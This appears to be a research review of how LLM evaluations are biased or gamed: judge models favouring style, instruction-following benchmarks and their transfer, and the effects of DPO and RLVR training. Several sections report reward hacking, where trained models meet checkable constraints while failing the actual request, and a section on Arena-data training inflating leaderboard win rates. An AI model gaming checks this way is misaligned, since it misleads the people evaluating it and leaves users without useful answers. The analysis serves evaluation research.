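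If $w_j$ is larger than $w_r$, the judge will sometimes choose a better-presented answer that is worse for the reader. Suppose tuning improves presentation by 2 points and lowers content quality by 1. With $w_r = 0.25$, the reader is worse off by half a point, but with $w_j = 1$, the judge records a gain of one point. If content quality had stayed the same, the reader would have been better off too, and the judge would only have overstated the gain.

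How much weight a judge should give style depends on the request. Style is most of what a user wants from a wedding speech, but good layout can't make up for a wrong number in an answer about the dose of a medicine. A judge that gives style roughly the same weight for every request will undervalue it for some and overvalue it for others.

Human votes cannot simply make up for what judge models underweight, because voters may also be swayed by a long or confident answer, which is why Arena corrects for style. A better test would measure what people can do with the answer, such as whether someone who asked about a broken printer got it working, but few benchmarks collect this kind of data.

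In the stricter *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) hold that order, length and format should never change a verdict if the meaning stays the same, and they train a judge to ignore them. This is plainly right for order, because the position of an answer in a comparison makes no difference to the user. Format is less clear-cut, because a timetable is easier to use as a table than as a paragraph. Format can also be what the user asked for, such as exactly three bullet points.

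The training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human annotators from 69.6% to 76.8% on one test. Without the stage that teaches the judge to ignore such cues, agreement still reached 75.7%. Either these cues decided few of the comparisons, or the annotators responded to some of them too.

Rewarding style is most clearly a mistake when the judge prefers a manner that doesn't suit the task. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, in *Style over Substance*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested judges on social conversations among several people. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which are much newer than those in Feuer and colleagues' experiments. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.11 to 0.17. Kappa corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

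$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the task had two equally common verdicts, these values would mean the judge and the person agreed 55% to 59% of the time. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench's opening questions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70.

The judge models could detect when a conversation had wandered far off topic, but they preferred lines that sounded like an AI assistant to lines that sounded like natural talk. People may also disagree about what makes a group conversation convincing, which would limit how well any judge could do. But that disagreement wouldn't explain the specific bias toward lines that sound like an assistant.

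The usual benchmarks contain little material of this kind. The closest is probably MT-Bench's ten roleplay questions and the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard v2. If a judge has the same preference on these prompts, a model could raise its score by sounding like a helpful assistant when the user asked it to play a sulking teenager.

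## Does instruction following carry over to new instructions?

IFEval and IFBench avoid the biases of judge models because they check answers with a program, which counts words the same way whatever the tone of the answer. But developers can train a model on the same constraints that the program checks. A model trained on word limits and comma bans may still fail when a user asks for something slightly different. Researchers have tested how far the skill carries over by changing the type of constraint, its wording and its place in the conversation.

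### New types of constraint

In mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but most scored below 50% on IFBench's 58 new constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues name GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet among those below 50%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did better. The gap was wider for small models. For example, Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

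Scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, published results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 77.1% and GPT-5.5 with 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by two models with 82.9%. The margin of error with 294 questions is about four points, so the differences between these three are too small to rank them.

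In its May article, Ai2 said most tests in Artificial Analysis's main index saturate within about six months but IFBench had not. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated leading models well enough. The current version of the index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, also excludes IFBench, though Artificial Analysis still runs it separately.

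Calling IFBench saturated seems odd, because model families were more than 20 points apart on it. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same overall index score, but Gemini was about 20 points ahead on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that laboratories mostly train for coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves instruction following. If he is right, an IFBench score depends heavily on whether a developer trained for the kind of constraint it tests.

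The constraints in IFBench are no longer new. Pyatkin and colleagues released the checking programs with the benchmark, and Goldstein and colleagues have since added IFBench-style constraints to one of their training mixtures. A score of 83% in 2026 is evidence of transfer only if the developer kept these constraints out of training.

A model can also get a high score while answering poorly. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three judge models rate how well leading models answered the requests in IFBench. Models that met more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00. Some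 of the rise in IFBench scores may therefore come from models meeting constraints at the expense of answering the request.

### Overfitting or harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the original gap to overfitting: models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than how to follow instructions in general. But they also chose some of the new constraints because they were difficult, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. A model with no special training on either set of constraints might therefore also score lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

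The number of constraints per prompt does not explain the gap, since IFBench has fewer on average and should be easier in this respect. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of IFEval's prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, an average of 1.54. In IFBench, 256 prompts have one and 44 have two, an average of 1.15.

Differences within IFBench suggest that difficulty matters. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B met 45.3% of the constraints on counting, 35.2% on format, 13.3% on sentences and 7.0% on words. The model had trained on none of these types, so unfamiliarity alone should not make it do six times as well on counting as on words.

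A simple control would be to run both benchmarks on a model finished before IFEval came out in November 2023. Neither list existed then, so the gap between the model's scores would mostly reflect the benchmarks' difference in difficulty. Older models are generally weaker, though, and the same difference in difficulty can produce a different gap in a weaker model.

A crossed experiment would deal with that. Researchers would train one copy of a model on IFEval's types and another on IFBench's, then test both copies on both benchmarks. Let $g_E$ be the IFEval score minus the IFBench score for the copy trained on IFEval's types, and $g_B$ the same difference for the other copy. If practice helps equally on both benchmarks, then

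$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{g_E + g_B}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{familiarity} = \frac{g_E - g_B}{2}$$

If the first copy scores 90 and 45 and the second scores 65 and 70, then $g_E = 45$ and $g_B = -5$. In that case, IFBench is 20 points harder and practice adds 25 points.

Pyatkin and colleagues ran part of such an experiment by training Tülu 3 on 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they included. Familiarity with the constraints therefore raises IFEval scores. The original gap probably had both causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

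### The same request in other words

A model could also overfit to IFEval's particular prompts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this with IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of the 541 original prompts. A language model wrote the variants, and another checked them against the code of IFEval's grading programs. The variants are of three kinds, with three of each:

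- **Rephrasing** keeps the task and the constraint. "Write a blog post" of at least 400 words becomes "Write a blog-style article" of at least 400 words.
- **An added requirement** asks for something compatible with the original, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraint.
- **A changed constraint or task** might ask for around 450 words instead of at least 400, or for the same format in a different situation.

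The benchmark's measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model passes all ten versions. If $s_{ij}$ is 1 when the model passes version $j$ of prompt $i$ and 0 when it fails, then

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

Reliable@10 gives a model credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions. All 46 models scored lower on this measure than on IFEval. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, 18.3%, going from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on reliable@10. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, 61.8%, going from 58.0% to 22.2%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th to 7th among the open models.

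These drops look worse than they are, because even a model that handles every version equally well is more likely to fail at least once in ten attempts than in a single attempt. For comparison, Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling and counted the prompts that a model passed every time.

| Model | IFEval, one attempt | Same prompt, all ten attempts | Ten versions, all passed |
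|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

For the three Qwen models, more than half of the total drop occurs even when the prompt stays the same. Changing the prompt lowers the score by another 12 to 18 points.

Little of that comes from wording alone. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rephrasings for 88.9% of prompts, only 3.2 points below its score on the originals. With the added requirements the figure was 80.0%, and with changed constraints or tasks it was 80.6%. Some of those variants are harder than the originals. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that writing "around" a number of words was more difficult than writing "at least" or "at most" that number, and that moving a limit from 600 to 610 words could make many answers fail.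 IFEval++ is therefore evidence that models are brittle when requirements change slightly, but it gives little evidence that they have memorised IFEval's phrasing.

Models followed some constraints far less consistently than others. Six strong models followed an instruction to write entirely in capitals in 79.7% of cases on average, but followed it in all ten versions of a prompt only 38.7% of the time. For an instruction to put a title in double angle brackets, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%.

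Dong and colleagues also found errors in IFEval. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the scoring program passed only answers that used it fewer than six times. Another required the model to repeat exactly a sentence that contained commas, but also banned commas. They corrected these prompts before running their tests. A model that follows the prompts cannot get a perfect score on the uncorrected benchmark.

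Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on more variants of IFEval's prompts, excluding exact copies of the test versions, raised its reliability score (reliable@10) from about 35% to above 45%. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, lowered the score slightly.

### The same constraints later in a conversation

A model that does well on IFBench may do much worse when the same types of constraint appear in a longer conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types in conversations of 4 to 10 user messages. Each conversation has one to three constraints, and the final answer has to meet all of them. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 48.4% of the conversations. It scored 77.1% on IFBench in tests by Artificial Analysis.

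Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in at least one of eight attempts, so the tasks were possible. They expected a constraint in the opening message to apply until the end, though a real user who asks for five numbers in one answer may not want five in the next. Models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, which suggests they did not read the constraints as applying to a single answer. Conversations of ten messages were also no harder than those of four.

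Adding constraints made a much larger difference. With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as with one. ComplexIF averages 1.7 constraints per task and IFBench averages 1.15, so conversation alone does not explain Gemini's 29-point drop.

ComplexIF has a second set of tasks, in which a judge model assesses requirements such as tone and audience. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these, so the models best at meeting checkable constraints are not necessarily the best at following other instructions.

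### What training carries over

Comparing finished models cannot show what a given kind of training teaches, because developers rarely disclose all their data. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore trained their own models using RLVR, with a reward for each constraint met. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval and from 29 types they created for training. None of the constraints came from IFBench, although a few of the training types closely resemble its test types.

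This training raised the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain is larger in points, but the model had more room to improve there. Training removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench, so the skill transferred to new instructions, but the model improved more on the types it had practised.

Several choices in the training data affected the result:

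- **More constraints per prompt helped.** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three and no IFBench prompt more than two.
- **More types helped.** A larger and more varied set of training constraints improved results on held-out types.
- **Number ranges mattered.** A model might practise limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then face limits of 1 to 20. Such separate ranges gave consistently lower IFEval scores than identical ones. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well as training on the same range, and often better.

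So a model can learn a sentence limit as a type without fully learning to apply it to any number.

Pyatkin and colleagues also left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing those on capital letters or format hardly changed it. This difference may mainly reflect how much the model still had to learn in each category, rather than whether capitals and format can be learned from other constraints. Before this training, the model already scored 82.9% on capitals and 94.2% on format, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length.

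They compared RLVR with DPO on the same 31,751 prompts, again starting from the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Further DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| RLVR | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that RLVR consistently does better, but in this experiment its advantage was clear only on the instruction types the model was trained on. It leads by ten points on IFEval, while its 1.3-point lead on IFBench is well within the margin of error.

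Reasoning before answering may improve transfer to new instructions. The Qwen2.5-7B base model, trained to reason first, scored 53.7% on IFBench, while the already tuned version scored 45.9%. Their IFEval scores were similar, at 87.8% and 89.1%. The two models also had different starting points, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the IFBench gap.

Training on single requests helped with multi-turn rewriting much more than the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on IFBench's multi-turn rewriting tasks after training on single requests, compared with 68.6% after training on rewriting itself. But the model trained on rewriting scored only 34.7% on single requests, up from 31.3% before this training.

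All these tests use constraints that a program can check, and Yoon and colleagues found much less transfer to other instructions. They applied the same kind of training to five small models or settings, using IFEval's constraints and the 29 training types. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which include requirements that a reader has to judge, the trained models beat their starting versions on only 14 of 45 measures.

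Yoon and colleagues then changed the reward. Before training, they had the original model answer each request with and without its constraints, and measured how probable each answer was as a reply to the request alone. During training, an answer that met at least one constraint earned a bonus if its probability lay between those two values. Answers more probable than the unconstrained one earned no bonus, because models can make text more predictable by repeating phrases. IFBench scores rose less this time, to 34.6%, but answer quality held at 4.59 and the models improved on 40 of the 45 measures. The models with lower IFBench scores were therefore better at following other kinds of instruction.

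### Constraints on content and on parts of an answer

Goldstein and colleagues found that most leading models do well on LIFT-Bench tasks with outlines but much worse on flat ones, where each requirement covers the whole document. The table gives average scores out of 1.

| Model | With outlines | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
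| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Contradictory requirements may lower the flat scores, but by at most 0.16, since Kimi K3 reaches 0.84. That is less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall. Some models evidently handle requirements for one section much better than requirements for a whole answer, so a ranking based on one kind would not predict the ranking on the other. The judge tends to overlook violations, which probably raises scores on both kinds.

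Adding requirements elsewhere in a document also lowered scores, especially for the weaker model. When Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more to other sections, GPT-5.5's score on that section fell by 1.5% per step and GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%.

For training, they compared LIFT-Train, a set of similar document tasks, with IFTrain, the training constraints released alongside IFBench. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each for 180 steps:

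| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train added 40 points on its own benchmark but about one point or less on every other benchmark, so a wider variety of requirements did not by itself produce wider transfer. Part of the 40 points may not reflect better instruction following, because the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, and the model could have learned to get high scores from that judge in other ways. None of the four changes on the last two benchmarks, which resemble neither training set, exceeds two points, and chance could explain them all, though Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that only LIFT-Train improved scores there.

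Training on LIFT-Train's flat tasks, which look like IFTrain's but also reward content, did avoid one serious failure. During training on IFTrain, the median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some training answers contained little more than the required keywords.

Within LIFT-Bench, training on one kind of task improved scores on the other. Training the larger model, Qwen3-32B, only on tasks with outlines raised its score on flat tasks from 0.604 to 0.805. This was about two-thirds of the gain from training on both kinds, which raised the score to 0.896. Training only on flat tasks raised the score on tasks with outlines from 0.691 to 0.798, a little under half of the gain from the combined training.

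## What changes when a model is preference-tuned

Training on checkable constraints can raise one score and lower others, so researchers need several kinds of test to see what the tuning changed. When they test the same model before and after training, any change in score must come from the training, how they ran the test, or chance.

### Three models before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") for such comparisons. It combines 19 existing tests with fixed answers and reports three scores. The table groups its 152,380 items by score.

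| Score | Items | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000 items), BBH (6,750), GPQA, hard maths problems, most of LiveBench |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval (540), LiveBench's instruction-following tasks (200) |
| Safety | 129,090 | Twelve tests of social bias, toxic language, harmful requests and similar risks |

The first group covers more than knowledge. Just over half of its items come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and most of the rest test reasoning, maths or programming. The margin of error is about 0.5 points for knowledge and 0.3 for safety, but about 3.5 for instruction following because that score depends on only 740 prompts.

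Feuer and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

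Judged only by Arena-Hard, the Magpie model was far better after preference tuning, with a score 22.8 points higher. Its other scores changed much less. Safety rose by 5.0 points and instruction following by 1.9, which is well within the margin of error, while knowledge fell by 1.8.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning trades world knowledge for safety and instruction following. All three knowledge scores fell by more than the margin, which is fairly good evidence of a loss, although the models are not independent because they share a base model and preference data. The evidence that instruction following improved is poor, since one of the three scores fell and chance could explain all three changes. Safety scores rose for all three models, but only Magpie, which started lowest, gained more than a point.

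One safety test, WMDP, has questions about dangerous subjects and counts wrong answers as good, so a model that lost knowledge would appear safer. But WMDP makes up less than 3% of the safety items, so it can explain very little of Magpie's five points.

Other tuning methods produced a similar pattern on the UltraChat model. Three of the four alternatives to DPO lowered knowledge by 1.1 to 1.9 points. The fourth, ORPO, trains the model to imitate the preferred answer while also learning to favor it over the rejected one. It slightly raised knowledge and instruction following but lowered safety by 4.8 points. All the methods raised Arena-Hard scores. The paper reports two starting Arena-Hard scores for this model, 9.2 and 4.4, and two safety scores after DPO, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

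### How much the fine-tuning data matters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed SOS-Bench scores more than DPO did. When Feuer and colleagues compared models trained on different SFT datasets, dataset size predicted knowledge, instruction following and safety better than the method used to select the examples did. Instruction following improved most with size. Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow this trend. The same comparison on Mistral 7B, another base model, gave weaker correlations in the same direction.

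Training on varied data sometimes gave better results than training on specialised data. Bagel, a mixed set of 4 million examples, gave a coding score of 18.6, while Replete Coder, a set of 2.8 million programming examples, gave 5.3. Bagel also gave a maths score of 10.7, compared with 3.3 for MetaMath, a set of 400,000 maths examples. But Numina-CoT, another maths set, gave 13.0. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety, because the datasets also differ in quality and format, and Bagel's recipe includes preference tuning.

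*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* offers a cleaner test of dataset size because it compares whole datasets with their own subsets. Its method selects examples that make related requests easier for a model to answer when included in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, using either all the examples or the best 10%.

In all four combinations, the selected 10% scored about 2 to 6.5 points lower on IFEval than the full dataset. Four other selection methods also scored lower than the full dataset in every combination. But the selected examples raised MMLU by 1.6 to 5.2 points and MT-Bench by 0.4 to 0.6 on its ten-point scale. A judge model also preferred the resulting answers, with wins exceeding losses by 17% to 31% of prompts. A developer who relied on MT-Bench would have chosen the smaller dataset and missed that the model had become worse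 at following exact instructions.

The paper's explanation is that instruction following depends more on wide coverage than on carefully chosen examples. That fits Feuer and colleagues' finding, but the experiment changed the amount of training as well as the coverage. Three passes through a tenth of the data take a tenth as many training steps as three passes through all of it. Shorter training also changes the base model less, which may explain the higher MMLU scores. More SFT data improved knowledge in one of the two papers and reduced it in the other.

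### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Pyatkin and colleagues give a more favourable picture of DPO in their IFBench paper. They list scores for Tülu 3 8B after each stage of its training, and for a version they trained on checkable constraints after DPO. BBH is the set of reasoning tasks in SOS-Bench, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
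|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.4 | 72.8 | 20.7 | 65.9 | 69.7 | 76.2 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 84.3 |
| RLVR (the released Tülu 3) | 34.5 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 87.6 |
| DPO, then constraint training | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 83.2 |

DPO nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score, and the gains on IFEval, GSM8K and MMLU are too large to be due to chance. The 4.8-point gain on IFBench is about as large as the margin of error. The improvements probably reflect more than a change of style, since only AlpacaEval uses a judge model.

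Constraint training then raised the IFEval score by 11.1 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.2. DPO had raised both scores, but these opposite changes show that the two benchmarks do not measure the same ability. The MMLU score also lost 2.3 of the 2.8 points it had gained, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe it as staying comparable.

The model had learned to prioritize the constraints over the request. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from each request and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answers met what remained. The model's ratings were lower after this training. In an extreme case, the prompt posed a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold many times without mentioning the flowers.

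To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. If $V$ is the reward for meeting constraints and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

An answer gets the bonus only if it meets a constraint and the reward model rates it well. After 1,100 steps, AlpacaEval was back at 31.6, but IFEval was only 86.1 and IFBench 30. Recovering most of the AlpacaEval score therefore meant losing about three quarters of the gain on IFBench, though the shorter training may account for some of that loss.

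*Olmo 3* reports a similar trade-off. During RLVR, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lost its AlpacaEval gain from DPO, while its IFBench score rose sharply. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, rose from 74.8 after DPO to 77.9 after RLVR. Olmo's RLVR stage covered maths and code as well as instruction following, which may be why it avoided the decline that followed training on constraints alone.

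A training stage can also help by preparing the model for the next one. *Olmo 3* reports larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same for IFEval, where constraint training reached 89.7% from the DPO model and 85.8% from the SFT model. The difference on IFBench was only two points. Scores taken immediately before and after DPO don't measure this benefit.

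### Why the two studies disagree on knowledge

DPO lowered knowledge scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points on SOS-Bench but raised Tülu 3's MMLU score by 2.8 points. Part of this disagreement comes from differences between the tests. On BBH, which both studies used, Tülu 3 lost a point during DPO. BBH makes up 30% of SOS-Bench's knowledge items, so the studies may agree more on reasoning puzzles than the overall figures suggest. But differences between the tests cannot explain all of the disagreement, because more than half of SOS-Bench's knowledge items are MMLU-style questions, on which Tülu 3 improved.

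Feuer and colleagues expected the preference data to matter. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tests this by training the same SFT models with DPO on five datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu preference data. MMLU scores changed by about a point or less in nine of the ten cases. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 2.3 points after training on preferences between pieces of code.

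Tuning on UltraFeedback appears to have raised MMLU-Pro scores slightly, from 28.1 to 28.4 for Llama and from 43.3 to 43.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so this dataset does not always lower knowledge scores. Tuning on the Tülu data raised Llama's MMLU score by 1.2 points, less than half the gain Pyatkin and colleagues report from what looks like much the same recipe.

Findings may also disagree because some researchers trained their models harder than others. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures average accuracy on ten tests of question answering and common sense. With DPO, accuracy depended strongly on the drift penalty $\beta$, and all the methods tested could lower accuracy by the fifth pass through the data. Two sets of DPO results can therefore come from training of quite different strength.

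*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also found small effects. Ordinary DPO raised MMLU scores from 71.9 to 72.8 for Qwen3-8B and from 52.8 to 53.2 for a small Gemma 4 model. The paper's variant, meant to update a model's knowledge while limiting the influence of style, lowered the Gemma score by three points.

Across these studies, one round of DPO on a small model usually changes a knowledge score by less than three points, with gains in some results and losses in others. Nobody has run the SOS-Bench and Tülu recipes through both sets of tests, which would separate the effect of the training from that of the measurement. Chat scores changed much more in every study that also measured them. Magpie's Arena-Hard score rose by more than twelve times as much as its knowledge score fell.

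### Training close to the test and far from it

A large gain on a chat benchmark may depend on how closely the training data resemble its prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with data from Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere for the same number of steps. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training sets, and the rest came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, maths, code and multilingual material. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the result concerns the choice of data and not preference tuning itself.

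| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not generalise beyond Arena.

The win rates support the first half of this conclusion. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, where visitors often repeat one another's prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with plenty of Arena data could gain 26 points without a better training method. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the gains generalise, because conversations about code and travel plans probably wouldn't teach a model much anatomy or law. Requests from outside Arena, such as WildBench's, would have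 shown whether the model also answered other people better.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran that kind of test in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5 nano compared each summary with a human reference. The table gives the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

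| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that a reward model scores above the group's average. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO overspecialises and that GRPO prevents this.

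However, the gap between the two domains is a misleading measure of breadth. DPO trained on Reddit material and raised the score by 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news, so the gap widened even though both scores improved. GRPO's gap is small mainly because it scored much lower than DPO on Reddit posts, while the two methods are level on news. Similarly, after OLMo 3 7B went through SFT on both kinds of text, DPO on Reddit preferences added 46 points on Reddit posts and 26 on news.

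Most of the improvement carried over for Llama and more than half for OLMo, but a substantial part was limited to the training material. This is the clearest case where both the broad and the narrow readings are true. A judge model scored both domains, so the part that carried over may include a writing style that the judge scores highly in any domain.

A second task shows how a judge can miss poor transfer. The researchers tuned Llama on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested it on a cooking forum. When one user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the bird, the tuned model wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. Win rates hardly differed between the forums, but when the judge's instructions penalised answers in the wrong style for the forum, the DPO model's win rate on cooking fell by 3.9 points, from 61.5% to 57.6%. The SFT model's win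 rate also fell, by 3.0 points, so DPO was not the main cause of the mismatch.

DPO also reduced variety. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. The SFT model scored 0.46 and the DPO model 0.24.

Training on news with a larger model's summaries as the preferred answers reduced variety further. It raised the DPO model's win rate on news to 78.5%, but about 10% of the summaries followed one template that opens with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% for models trained on Reddit data and for the human summaries. A benchmark that scores one answer at a time cannot penalise this repetition.

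### How a knowledge score can move without a change in knowledge

A model can know an answer and still lose the mark. When a program looks for the answer in the model's text, the score is roughly

$$\text{score} = a \times k$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that the program can read and $k$ the share of those that are right. With $k$ fixed at 70%, a fall in $a$ from 98% to 95% lowers the score from 68.6% to 66.5%. A model that has learned to wrap its answers in friendly explanation could lose two points this way, about as much as the Magpie model lost, without forgetting anything.

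Other tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options instead of reading its text. This avoids the problem of unreadable answers but creates another for chat models, which are trained with special markers around each message, together called a chat template. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, the chat-tuned Gemma model scored 29.0% on MMLU without its template, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After further training on plain text, it scored 52.8%. The paper attributes the low score to the format, and the further training is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to nearly a quarter of MMLU.

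Templates also affect scores on written answers. Feuer and colleagues gave a version of Llama 3 8B the LiveBench questions under three templates, with the same weights each time. Its average score ranged from 18.8 to 24.1, and its data-analysis score from 3.3 to 33.3. For a Mistral model, one template cut the instruction-following score from 38.7 to 8.2. Changing how each token was chosen moved another model's average by up to three points. These effects are larger than any change in knowledge that DPO produced on SOS-Bench, so a before-and-after comparison is reliable only if the test format suits both versions equally well.

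Refusals have a smaller effect. Preference data often reward a model for declining harmful requests or admitting uncertainty, and a cautious model may also decline some exam questions. On a test with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that used to guess on 8% of the questions and now declines them would lose two points, even though its knowledge hasn't changed and declining is more honest than guessing. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, it would lose only 0.8 points. Tests that compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options are unaffected, because the model cannot refuse.

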